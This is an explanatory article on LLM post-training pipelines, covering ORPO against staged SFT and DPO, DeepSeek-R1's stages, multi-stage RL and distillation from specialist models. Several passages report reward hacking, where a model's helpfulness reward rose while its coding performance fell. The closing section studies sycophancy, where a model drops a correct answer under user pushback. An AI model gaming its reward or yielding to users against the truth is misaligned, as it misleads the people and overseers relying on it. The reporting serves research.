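Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 all went through SFT before preference optimisation. In March 2024, Hong, Lee and Thorne at KAIST proposed combining the two stages. *ORPO* describes odds ratio preference optimisation, a loss that trains a base model directly on preference pairs, without an earlier SFT stage or a reference policy.

Hong and colleagues' argument starts from a side effect of SFT. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small Meta model, on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and found that the probability of the rejected answers rose too. Two answers to the same prompt tend to share a topic, a format and many words, so training on one also makes the other more likely, and the SFT loss has no term that directly lowers the rejected answer's probability. A staged pipeline has to correct this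 in the preference stage, but they argue that a small penalty during SFT is enough.

### The loss

ORPO scores an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, $p(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, so longer answers don't score lower merely for being longer. With $p_w$ for the preferred answer and $p_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

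The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, averaged over its tokens. The second compares the odds of the two answers, where an answer's odds are $p/(1-p)$, and shrinks as the preferred answer's odds rise relative to the other's. The weight $\lambda$ is small; the team used 0.1 for Mistral 7B.

Suppose $p_w = 0.5$ and $p_l = 0.4$. The odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the second term before weighting is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$. The SFT term is 0.69, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the total is 0.74. The gradient with respect to log-probability pushes the preferred answer up with a strength of 1.08 and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.07, so ORPO at this setting is mostly SFT with a mild correction. In the team's test with $\lambda = 0.1$, the rejected answers' probability did not fall during training. The gap between preferred and rejected answers opened because the preferred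 answers' probability rose faster.

DPO uses a reference policy to discourage large changes, while ORPO relies on the SFT term to keep the preferred answers likely. If both answers become less likely while the gap between them stays the same, DPO's loss does not change, but ORPO's rises. The SFT term can also teach a base model the chat format and when to stop, which Zephyr's DPO-only run did not learn. But at $\lambda = 1$, the preferred answers still became less likely along with the rejected ones, and the model did worse at maths, reasoning and extracting information than the one trained with $\lambda = 0.1$, though better at role-play and the humanities.

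Using odds rather than plain probabilities also matters without a reference model. With $p_w = 0.5$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ reaches 2 when $p_l$ falls to 0.12 for the odds version, 0.07 for a plain log-probability ratio, and about 0.00002 for a log-probability ratio scaled by $\beta = 0.2$. Hong and colleagues worried that such strong suppression would damage a model that had not yet learned the domain. In their test, the probability ratio quickly drove the rejected answers' log-probability below −4, while the odds ratio did so only after the model had overfitted.

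Without a reference model, ORPO needs two forward passes per pair where DPO needs four, unless developers compute the reference probabilities in advance.

### What the original experiments compared

The team trained OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and a separate reward model picked the better of two models' answers. ORPO won 69% to 84% of comparisons with SFT alone and 66% to 86% with SFT followed by PPO. Its win rate against SFT followed by DPO rose with model size. On HH-RLHF, ORPO won 42% of these comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, it won 49%, 51% and 58%.

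Results for the larger models were mixed. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 71.8% on AlpacaEval after ORPO, compared with 50.6% after SFT and DPO. Mistral 7B trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone scored 87.9%, below Zephyr's 90.6%, but reached 91.4% with Argilla's cleaned version of the data. Matching Zephyr without its UltraChat dialogues was a significant reduction in training data at the time.

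The controlled comparisons did not give each method equal training. ORPO ran for ten epochs on the OPT, Phi-2 and Llama 2 models, and the team kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. The baselines had one epoch of SFT and up to three of DPO. With Llama 2 7B, SFT and DPO produced outputs that the team could not evaluate. This probably reflects a fault in that baseline, since Zephyr's developers had successfully trained a 7B model with the same two stages, but Hong and colleagues treat it as support for ORPO.

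### One stage against two on the same data

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran a fairer test with Llama 3.1 8B. They used only UltraFeedback, so that both versions learned from the same answers. The one-stage version applied ORPO to the base model for one or two epochs. The two-stage version had one epoch of SFT, then one epoch of preference training with ORPO's odds-ratio term, with or without the SFT term. They tuned the learning rate for each version.

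Adding a separate SFT stage improved results for both ORPO and ASFT, another one-stage method. Extra compute is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the two-stage version processed three answers per prompt (one in an epoch of SFT and two in an epoch of preference training), while a two-epoch ORPO run processed four.

Gorbatovski and colleagues had predicted this from the algebra. The odds-ratio term expands to

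$$-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l) + \log\big(p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big),$$

which already contains the SFT loss on the preferred answer, so adding that loss again may be redundant. Learning rates offer another possible explanation. The two-stage version used $6 \times 10^{-6}$ for SFT and between $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ for preference training, whereas a one-stage run has to use the same rate for both. The team also added a scaling factor $\beta$ to the log-odds, which improved ORPO further. After tuning, none of the methods they compared clearly beat ordinary DPO.

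The results favour keeping a separate SFT stage, but it can be short. The team trained seven SFT checkpoints on 1% to 100% of UltraChat's roughly 208,000 dialogues and applied each preference method to every checkpoint. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score with 5% to 10% of the dialogues.

Other recent comparisons start ORPO from models that have already had SFT, so they test its loss rather than the effect of combining the two stages. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of detecting security flaws in code, ORPO beat DPO when both started from a checkpoint with one epoch of SFT. Increasing SFT from one epoch to five raised DPO's score by a relative 35% and ORPO's by 14.5%, which put DPO ahead. This is consistent with ORPO doing some of the SFT itself.

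Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. Of these, ORPO had the highest GSM8K average, 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Plain SFT on reference solutions scored 54.4% in the same study, so ORPO's lead over DPO may come from its SFT term.

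On narrow tasks, the arrangement of stages can matter very little. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy between 89.5% and 90.1% at recognising paraphrases for SFT alone, DPO alone and two schedules combining them. Its preference pairs contained almost the same information as the labels. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), where models filled gaps in code, SFT on the preferred answers did about as well as ORPO on the full pairs, while DPO collapsed. By contrast, on word problems that a model must turn into mathematical programs, *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 34.1% accuracy after SFT, 18.9% after DPO and 40.2% after both, although the combined run had more training than either stage alone.

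### Forgetting between stages

A more general argument for joint training is that a model forgets the first objective while it learns the second. As an artificial example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, with an SFT loss of $\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and a preference loss of $(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$.

| Training | Final θ | SFT loss | Preference loss |
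|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, then preference training with no penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both losses at once | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SFT, then preference training with an added penalty θ² | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a penalty, the second stage completely undoes the first. Joint training halves the total loss. A penalty for leaving the SFT checkpoint gives the same result, so it can partly replace joint training. Stopping early also helps. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, the second stage reaches 0.47 after six steps and 0.52 after seven.

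The example overstates how well the KL penalty prevents forgetting, because here the distance from the checkpoint is exactly the SFT loss. In a real model, the penalty acts only on prompts from the preference stage, and SFT may have taught skills that those prompts never use. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue for this reason in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that the penalty cannot prevent forgetting. InstructGPT's results support this, since raising the KL penalty did not remove its alignment tax.

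#### The theorem

Fernando and colleagues also prove that sequential training can end far from a good compromise. They treat the model as a softmax over fixed features,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y,x}),$$

with features of bounded size. This matches a language model in which training changes only the final layer. The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, with the same number of steps in each. It states that for some datasets, and any weight $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, the combined loss $\lambda f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}$ stays a constant amount above its minimum, however long both stages run.

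The proof constructs such a case from one preference pair, one SFT example and a single adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter always lowers the SFT loss and raises the DPO loss. The proof works out the case where the two losses are weighted equally, and sequential training then ends at least 0.25 above the minimum.

The theorem needs only one bad case, so it doesn't estimate how often real datasets conflict this strongly. Fernando and colleagues compared their own SFT and preference data and found some inconsistency between answers to similar prompts, which they describe as less conclusive than the constructed conflict. The theorem also reverses the usual order of stages, ending with SFT with no penalty, whereas DPO after SFT has the SFT checkpoint as an anchor. The evidence about the usual order comes only from experiments.

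#### Joint methods, gains and cost

Adding the two losses at every step, a method the paper calls Mix, is slow because each step processes two kinds of data. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that need less computation. At each step, ALRIGHT makes a DPO update with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT update otherwise. Under the same assumptions as the first theorem, they prove that ALRIGHT's combined loss approaches the minimum as training continues. MAXRIGHT estimates how far each loss is from its own minimum, weights the two gaps by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and makes an update on the loss with the larger weighted gap. It needs two preliminary training runs to estimate the minima, though developers can reuse those estimates.

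They tested the methods on Llama 3 8B with LoRA. The sequential baseline used the usual order, SFT then DPO. The ranges below cover three ways of dividing four epochs, or the corresponding values of $\lambda$. The win rate comes from GPT-4 Turbo, which compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the test data.

| Method | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
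| Sequential | 72.68–73.18 | 57.19–65.62 | – |
| Mix | 72.29–73.45 | 81.88–88.42 | Up to 58% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.65–75.50 | 85.78–88.28 | Little or none |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.35–74.24 | 83.75–86.56 | Little or none |

ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT raise the win rate by at least 20 points in every setting, but their MMLU gains are small and inconsistent. Fernando and colleagues write that both methods consistently beat the baselines on MMLU, but each method scores lower than sequential training in one of the three settings.

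The large win-rate gain probably comes from the jointly trained models keeping more of the SFT style. GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers, while the preference data came from older, chattier conversations. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model mentioned lures, hooks and "stuff", then pretended to take a worm from a container. The jointly trained models gave fuller lists, closer to what GPT-4 would write. The judge was also a GPT-4 model. The gain is therefore good evidence that sequential training causes forgetting, but weaker evidence that joint training learns preferences better. In a similar test on the smaller Pythia-1B, sequential training got closer to the minimum of the preference loss.

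The team also used the same learning rate for SFT and DPO. Zephyr's developers used much lower rates for preference training, as did Gorbatovski and colleagues, and doing the same here would probably have reduced the forgetting.

#### Training in parallel and merging

Another option is to train two models separately from the same base model and combine their weights. In the one-weight example, averaging the two also gives $\theta = 0.5$. *PAFT* (Pentyala, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from Salesforce, used Zephyr's datasets to train one LoRA adapter with SFT and another with DPO, then merged them. It added a penalty to SFT that keeps most of its weight changes close to zero, so that the two adapters interfere less when merged.

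On Mistral 7B, the merged models averaged 64.1 to 65.2 on six benchmarks, depending on the merging method, compared with 63.9 for sequential training with the same penalty. Without the penalty, two of the five merging methods scored only 57.3 and 58.9. The gains look much larger on Llama 3 8B, where the merged models averaged 65.2 to 66.3 and sequential training 58.9. But that sequential score was about four points below SFT alone, so the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, on which DPO alone also did well, and they don't test whether a merged model can hold a conversation. Merging is worth trying, but these results are not strong evidence against sequential training.

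### Reasons to keep the stages separate

Separate stages can use different data, but ORPO takes its SFT examples from the preferred answers, so every example needs a rejected answer too. Tülu 3's 8B model used more than three times as many SFT prompts as preference pairs, and ORPO could not use the unpaired SFT examples without further work. ALRIGHT avoids this restriction by drawing from two datasets.

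ORPO also depends on the preferred answers being worth imitating. In Olmo 3, more SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers made the model worse, while DPO with the same answers as the preferred ones improved it. ORPO's dominant loss term would train the model to imitate those answers, so ORPO seems a poor match for delta learning. On-policy pairs are also harder to build, because a base model without SFT often can't produce usable answers to compare.

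According to Zhao and colleagues, SFT can make a rarely produced behaviour reachable, while offline preference training usually adjusts the balance among behaviours the model can already reach. Testing the model between these stages makes faults easier to locate. In Tülu 3's stage scores, for example, most of the 8B model's decline in safety came with DPO, which a single final score from a merged stage would not have shown.

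Reruns also take less compute when the stages are separate. Tülu 3 used 192 GPU-hours for SFT and 80 for DPO, so trying five preference datasets from one SFT checkpoint would take 592 GPU-hours. Five merged runs would take 1,360 if each used as much compute as both stages together, although ORPO could need less because it doesn't use a reference model.

Researchers lose a point of comparison when no SFT checkpoint exists. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains that even a single staged sequence cannot separate the effect of the current stage from what the model inherited from earlier ones. The study therefore compares five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Outsiders can compare a released ORPO model only with its base model. Checkpoints saved during the run would not separate the effects of supervised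 and preference training, because both terms of the loss act at every step.

A partial substitute is to repeat the run with $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only SFT on the same preferred answers. This requires the original data and settings and a second full training run. Comparing the two models would help show whether a change in sycophancy, for example, came from imitating the preferred answers or from contrasting them with the rejected ones.

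## DeepSeek-R1 and the pipelines that followed it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first teaching it to imitate good answers. Even ORPO, which merges two stages into one, starts with that imitation step. DeepSeek then built R1, a more usable assistant, with two supervised stages and two reinforcement-learning stages. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both models and gives scores for R1's intermediate checkpoints.

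### R1-Zero

The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek skipped SFT because its researchers suspected human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model tried. Written solutions often omit the checking and false starts behind them, so a model that imitates them may not learn to check its own work.

The team prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own pair of tags. A program rewarded correct answers and use of the tags, with equal weight. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

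R1-Zero's training used GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 sampled answers to each. A run that long takes a model far from its starting point, so the team replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps. Because the reference kept changing, the KL penalty could only slow the model's movement, unlike InstructGPT's, which tied the policy to one fixed SFT checkpoint.

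On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the team took the most common answer from several attempts. The average human competitor scores 37.8%. The starting score helps explain why the method worked. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, a group of 16 answers would include a correct one 93% of the time. Problems vary in difficulty, but the base model evidently solved enough of them for GRPO to have correct answers to reward.

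The base model had also seen many worked solutions. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the pretraining data contained a lot of written reasoning, and some of its web pages included answers generated by OpenAI models. So although R1-Zero had no supervised stage, it did not learn mathematical reasoning from scratch. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation for its scores, because it reached 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school maths olympiad (CNMO), which took place after the base model's data cutoff.

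As training went on, the answers grew longer, and words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became frequent after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as reflection that the model developed without instruction. But they doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200 and attribute a jump in length and accuracy to that change, so some of the late rise in "wait" may be due to longer answers.

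R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single reasoning trace, and its final summary gave only the answer. The reward did not favour clear writing or a consistent language. R1-Zero also did poorly on general requests, scoring 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

### The four stages of R1

R1's training began with SFT on a few thousand examples, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data. The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then produced more rewrites using theirs as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. SFT on this data produced a checkpoint called Dev1.

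The supplement describes the motive as mainly commercial, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. It also warns that users may place too much trust in this style, which reflects how DeepSeek prepared the data and is not evidence of human-like intelligence.

Reasoning RL then turned Dev1 into Dev2. The team added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept language mixing, which worsened without it, under control but slightly lowered coding scores.

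For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled several answers per problem from Dev2, the reasoning-RL checkpoint, and kept about 600,000 correct ones, leaving out traces with mixed languages or long paragraphs. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, partly from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. It then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base again on all 800,000 examples to produce Dev3. R1 therefore does not inherit Dev2's weights, and what it learned from the reasoning stage came through the sampled answers.

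The last stage, another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, added two learned reward models for general prompts. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used these rewards only in the final 400 steps because longer exposure led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

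| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (SFT) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (SFT from base) | R1 (final RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
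| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard, chat | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not from R1-Zero. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME before R1-Zero's training, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples was enough for Dev1 to reach 59.0% without any reinforcement learning of its own. Guo and colleagues describe that score as a partial degradation from R1-Zero, which they blame on the small cold-start set. The examples began as R1-Zero's own solutions, so SFT gave Dev1 much of the ability that R1-Zero had gained in a very expensive run. Dev3 is a stronger example of this, because it learned by imitating filtered answers and beat Dev2 on AIME.

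The final stage improved chat performance the most, raising AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. Part of the Arena-Hard gain may come from the reward model, because it was trained on pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had compared using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

R1 never matched R1-Zero on CNMO or GPQA. This fits DeepSeek's suspicion that human-style reasoning somewhat reduces ability, but R1-Zero also had far more training. The supplement lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating SFT data and 41,000 for R1. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000, excluding the base model's pretraining.

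DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero and R1, data samples, and six smaller models made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples. Its stated release does not include Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3. R1-Zero can't substitute for them because R1 was not trained from R1-Zero's weights. If R1 and R1-Zero behave differently, outsiders can't tell from the two models which of R1's stages caused the difference. They also can't rebuild Dev3 from samples of its data.

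### When a supervised stage is needed

DeepSeek-V3-Base had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens before R1-Zero's training began. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) looks for the point in pretraining at which a model becomes able to learn from its own answers. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them maths, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they trained three models on the same maths questions: one with only GRPO, one with only SFT on reference solutions, and one with SFT followed by GRPO.

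On GSM8K, reinforcement learning helped after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising the share of problems solved at the first attempt from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, GRPO alone beat SFT alone on this measure and matched the two combined, although the model was given no reference solutions in post-training. On the harder MATH problems, GRPO alone improved every checkpoint by 5 to 10 points but never caught up with SFT alone or the two combined.

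The early GSM8K results are less dependable than they look. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds brought large gains and others none, so the team ran four seeds and reported the best. Good and bad seeds could have nearly identical reward curves in training but very different results on test questions, so a developer watching only the training reward would not have noticed the failure.

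The order of stages also affected the variety of solutions. When GRPO followed SFT, pass@1 rose while pass@32 fell slightly, which the researchers call sharpening. When GRPO started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both rose, which they call expansion. They suggest that a model has fewer new solutions to discover if it has already seen the reference solutions. But the model without SFT started with a lower pass@32 and had more room to improve, and on GSM8K the two routes ended at about the same level. Expansion during training therefore doesn't mean that skipping SFT leaves the finished model with a wider range of solutions.

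When correct answers are rare, a developer could sample more answers per question instead of adding SFT. The team tried 5 and 64 answers per question. Both usually reached similar final accuracy, but 5 needed less compute early on. Suppose the model solves a question once in 64 attempts on average. A group of 64 answers contains a correct one 63% of the time, and a group of 5 only 8% of the time. But the same 64 samples can cover nearly 13 questions in groups of 5, and on average about one of those groups contains a correct answer.

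For one small model and one subject, the value of SFT depended on how far the task lay beyond what the base model could already do. That is consistent with R1-Zero and Ai2's Olmo 3 RL-Zero, since both had heavily trained base models. R1's cold start addressed readability instead. A program could check whether R1-Zero's answers were right, but the reward did not measure whether people could read them.

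### Longer chains of reinforcement learning

R1 changed what other developers tried. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called it "quite influential". By 2026 developers wanted models that could also search the web, use tools and work through large programming projects, and each of these abilities needs its own training environment. The table shows how several teams arranged their training, according to Interconnects.

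| Model | Date | Stages after base training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Six specialists trained by RL; SFT on their answers; one mixed RL stage |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | SFT; about six specialists; on-policy distillation into one model |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | SFT; reasoning RL; agentic RL; general RL |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists; on-policy distillation |
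| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | Three specialists trained by RL; SFT on their answers; a final RL stage |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | SFT; two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists |

GLM-5 is closest to the older pattern, because one model passes through every stage in turn. Amazon's Rufus-Air also follows this pattern and is more fully documented. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (*Rufus-Air*, 2026) started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages: SFT, reasoning, coding, instruction-following, three kinds of agent work, and finally reinforcement learning from a judge's preferences.

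The team ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model can exploit the reward. Maths and code come early because a program checks the answers. The preference stage comes last so that the model spends little time training against a judge it could learn to exploit. Instruction-following also uses a language model as judge, but the team placed it early because the model was already close to the desired behaviour and had little room to exploit the judge. Instruction-following also gained more from the reasoning checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint.

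Chang and colleagues point out that this order does not protect what earlier stages taught, because every stage updates the same weights. Their scores suggest modest losses. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell from 67.8% after the coding-agent stage to 65.6% in the finished model. Scores on Multi-Challenge, which tests long conversations, rose from 55.8% to 65.8% after the stage that targeted them. Oddly, the reasoning stage lowered AIME 2025 from 90.8% to 88.0% while it raised GPQA by 5.3 points. The stage table mostly lists the benchmarks each stage was meant to improve, so it could miss other losses.

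Timbers sees R1 as the point where SFT became mainly a cold start for reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues disagree, based on their own model, which used 9 million SFT examples. They think SFT builds most of the abilities that reinforcement learning later refines.

A pipeline can also return to SFT several times. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter maths model that first learned from millions of filtered solutions. Its developers then alternated SFT and reinforcement learning, aiming each stage at the current checkpoint's weaknesses. They report 94.01% on AIME 2026, though the model sometimes treats an ordinary request as a maths problem.

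Prignano and colleagues released the final model, base checkpoints and the value model from reinforcement learning, but they don't list the checkpoints between the alternating stages. DeepSeek had argued against using a value model for long reasoning because a model may revise its early steps later, which makes it hard to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Prignano and colleagues nevertheless used one in their later stages to identify which parts of a long answer deserved credit.

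### Why DPO faded

None of these recipes includes DPO. On the Interconnects podcast, Timbers said that DPO disappeared from leading recipes starting with R1, and that developers now bring preferences into the reinforcement-learning stage instead. R1 did this with a helpfulness reward model trained on pairs of answers, much as InstructGPT's was. DeepSeek left out a separate stage of training on fixed pairs, although its training software supported DPO.

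Lambert credits DPO with repairing flaws left by SFT on answers from other developers' models, but he thinks better pipelines need it less. A developer that generates SFT data from its own models, as DeepSeek did for Dev3, has less to correct. He still expects DPO to help teams that are building a first recipe and need easy gains.

Rufus-Air complicates this account. Its SFT data came from public datasets full of answers by DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models, and Lambert expects DPO to help in that situation. Chang and colleagues used no DPO, yet their model outscored the official GLM-4.5-Air assistant on all but one of their benchmarks. They did not test whether adding DPO would have helped, so reinforcement learning may have made the same corrections, or the model may still have the flaws.

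Timbers suspects that fashion played a part. He pointed to Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model that had three rounds of RLVR, then reinforcement learning on software engineering, and then a traditional stage with a preference-based reward. That last stage brought what he called "pretty massive gains". Rufus-Air's preference stage raised its win rate on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. These results are good reasons to keep training on preferences, but they are weaker evidence about DPO because both teams used reinforcement learning.

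Scoring new answers during training has an advantage over using fixed pairs, since the feedback follows the model as it changes. Once a team has set up reinforcement learning, a preference reward is also a fairly small addition. However, DPO did help before reinforcement learning in Ai2's Olmo 3 experiment, though with a 7-billion-parameter model whose SFT data relied on outside models. A comparison at R1's scale, with DPO added between Dev3 and the final stage, would be much more informative about leading recipes. Without one, Lambert's explanation is plausible, but it is also plausible that developers dropped a useful step because R1 had done well without it.

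### Distilling specialists into one model

Training every skill in one reinforcement-learning run has become expensive, and maths, coding and agent tasks eventually start to compete with one another. According to Interconnects, this is one reason developers train separate specialists and then combine them. Another is that different teams can work on different specialists at the same time.

Xiaomi named the newest way of combining them multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In outline, the method works as follows:

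1. The developer trains a general model with SFT. This becomes the student.
2. For each domain, such as maths, coding or safety, the developer trains a specialist teacher, usually with SFT and then reinforcement learning.
3. The student receives a prompt from one of the domains and writes its own answer.
4. The software passes this answer to the teacher for that domain. At each position, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
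5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new answers.

Writing $\pi_{k(x)}$ for the teacher that handles prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{k(x)}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\right].$$

This is the KL penalty from InstructGPT's objective with a teacher in place of the reference policy. It trains the model to match the teacher, whereas InstructGPT's penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy. Developers can also add a reward for correct answers.

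Suppose that at one position the student gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to 0.04. The teacher provides a target like this for every token, whereas GRPO gives a single reward for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. GRPO's rewards also provide no signal when every answer in a group is wrong, but the teacher's predictions still do.

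DeepSeek V3.2 and MAI-Thinking-1 combine their specialists more simply, by SFT on the specialists' answers. In theory, this off-policy training should correct fewer of the student's own mistakes, but Timbers said he did not know how much better on-policy distillation is in practice.

Nvidia's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra gives a partial measure, the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closes. If the student starts at 60, the teacher scores 80 and the student finishes at 75, distillation has closed 75% of the gap. Timbers read the results as showing that a noticeable gap usually remains. Lambert cautioned that he could not fully work out which checkpoints the table compares. The table also doesn't compare distillation with SFT on the teachers' answers, so it can't be used to answer Timbers' question.

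### Mismatched teachers and the case for releasing them

The method works less well when the teachers and the student were trained differently. Lambert read out a passage in which Nvidia reports that teachers from substantially different training pipelines did not combine well through straightforward distillation. Nvidia hypothesises that models with different SFT data learn to reason in different ways, so the student's partial answers are unfamiliar to the teacher and the teacher's predictions become a less reliable guide. For example, a teacher that has learned to plan a program before writing any code may provide little useful guidance halfway through an answer that started without a plan.

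Nvidia traced the problem to developing the teachers and the student in parallel. This weakens the organisational argument for specialists, because teams that want to work separately may first have to agree on their SFT data and starting checkpoint. Lambert thought keeping the teachers similar enough could itself become an organisational nightmare. Nvidia also found that it was better to bring in some teachers after others, so it distilled in two rounds.

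Timbers described another possible remedy from a paper he had read. The student learns to match the teacher in stages, first from a copy saved after, say, 250 steps of the teacher's reinforcement learning, then from one saved after 500, and so on. Each target is then closer to what the student already does. This would give developers a use for mid-stage checkpoints that they might otherwise delete.

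Lambert wants Nvidia to release some of the teachers together with the student from before distillation. Nvidia has already published many of its datasets, but an outside group studying distillation would still have to train the specialist teachers first. R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours give some idea of how much compute one very large reasoning specialist can require. With the released weights, researchers could start at the distillation stage and compare distillation with SFT on the same teachers' answers, or replace one teacher and see what changes.

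Access to the teachers would also help researchers explain the finished model. Distillation from ten teachers is a single stage, so comparing checkpoints from before and after it would reveal only that a behaviour appeared during distillation. Researchers would need to test the teachers themselves to find out whether the behaviour came from the safety teacher, the coding teacher or the combination.

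## Using stage checkpoints to find where sycophancy and political values change

The stage scores for Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and R1 mostly measure abilities the developers wanted to improve. Outsiders with the same checkpoints can also test for behaviour the developers did not report. One group has done this for sycophancy. Two others trained their own series of checkpoints and tracked the political opinions the models expressed.

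### A two-turn test of Olmo 3

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues studied one form of sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then objects with one of 11 set phrases, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer.

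The team used only questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly at first. Of MMLU's 14,042 test questions, 1,032 qualified, and the team sampled 1,000 of them. These are mostly easy questions, so a model that switches its answer was probably not guessing the first time.

Ai2 had released three post-training checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The table shows how often each one switched, in per cent.

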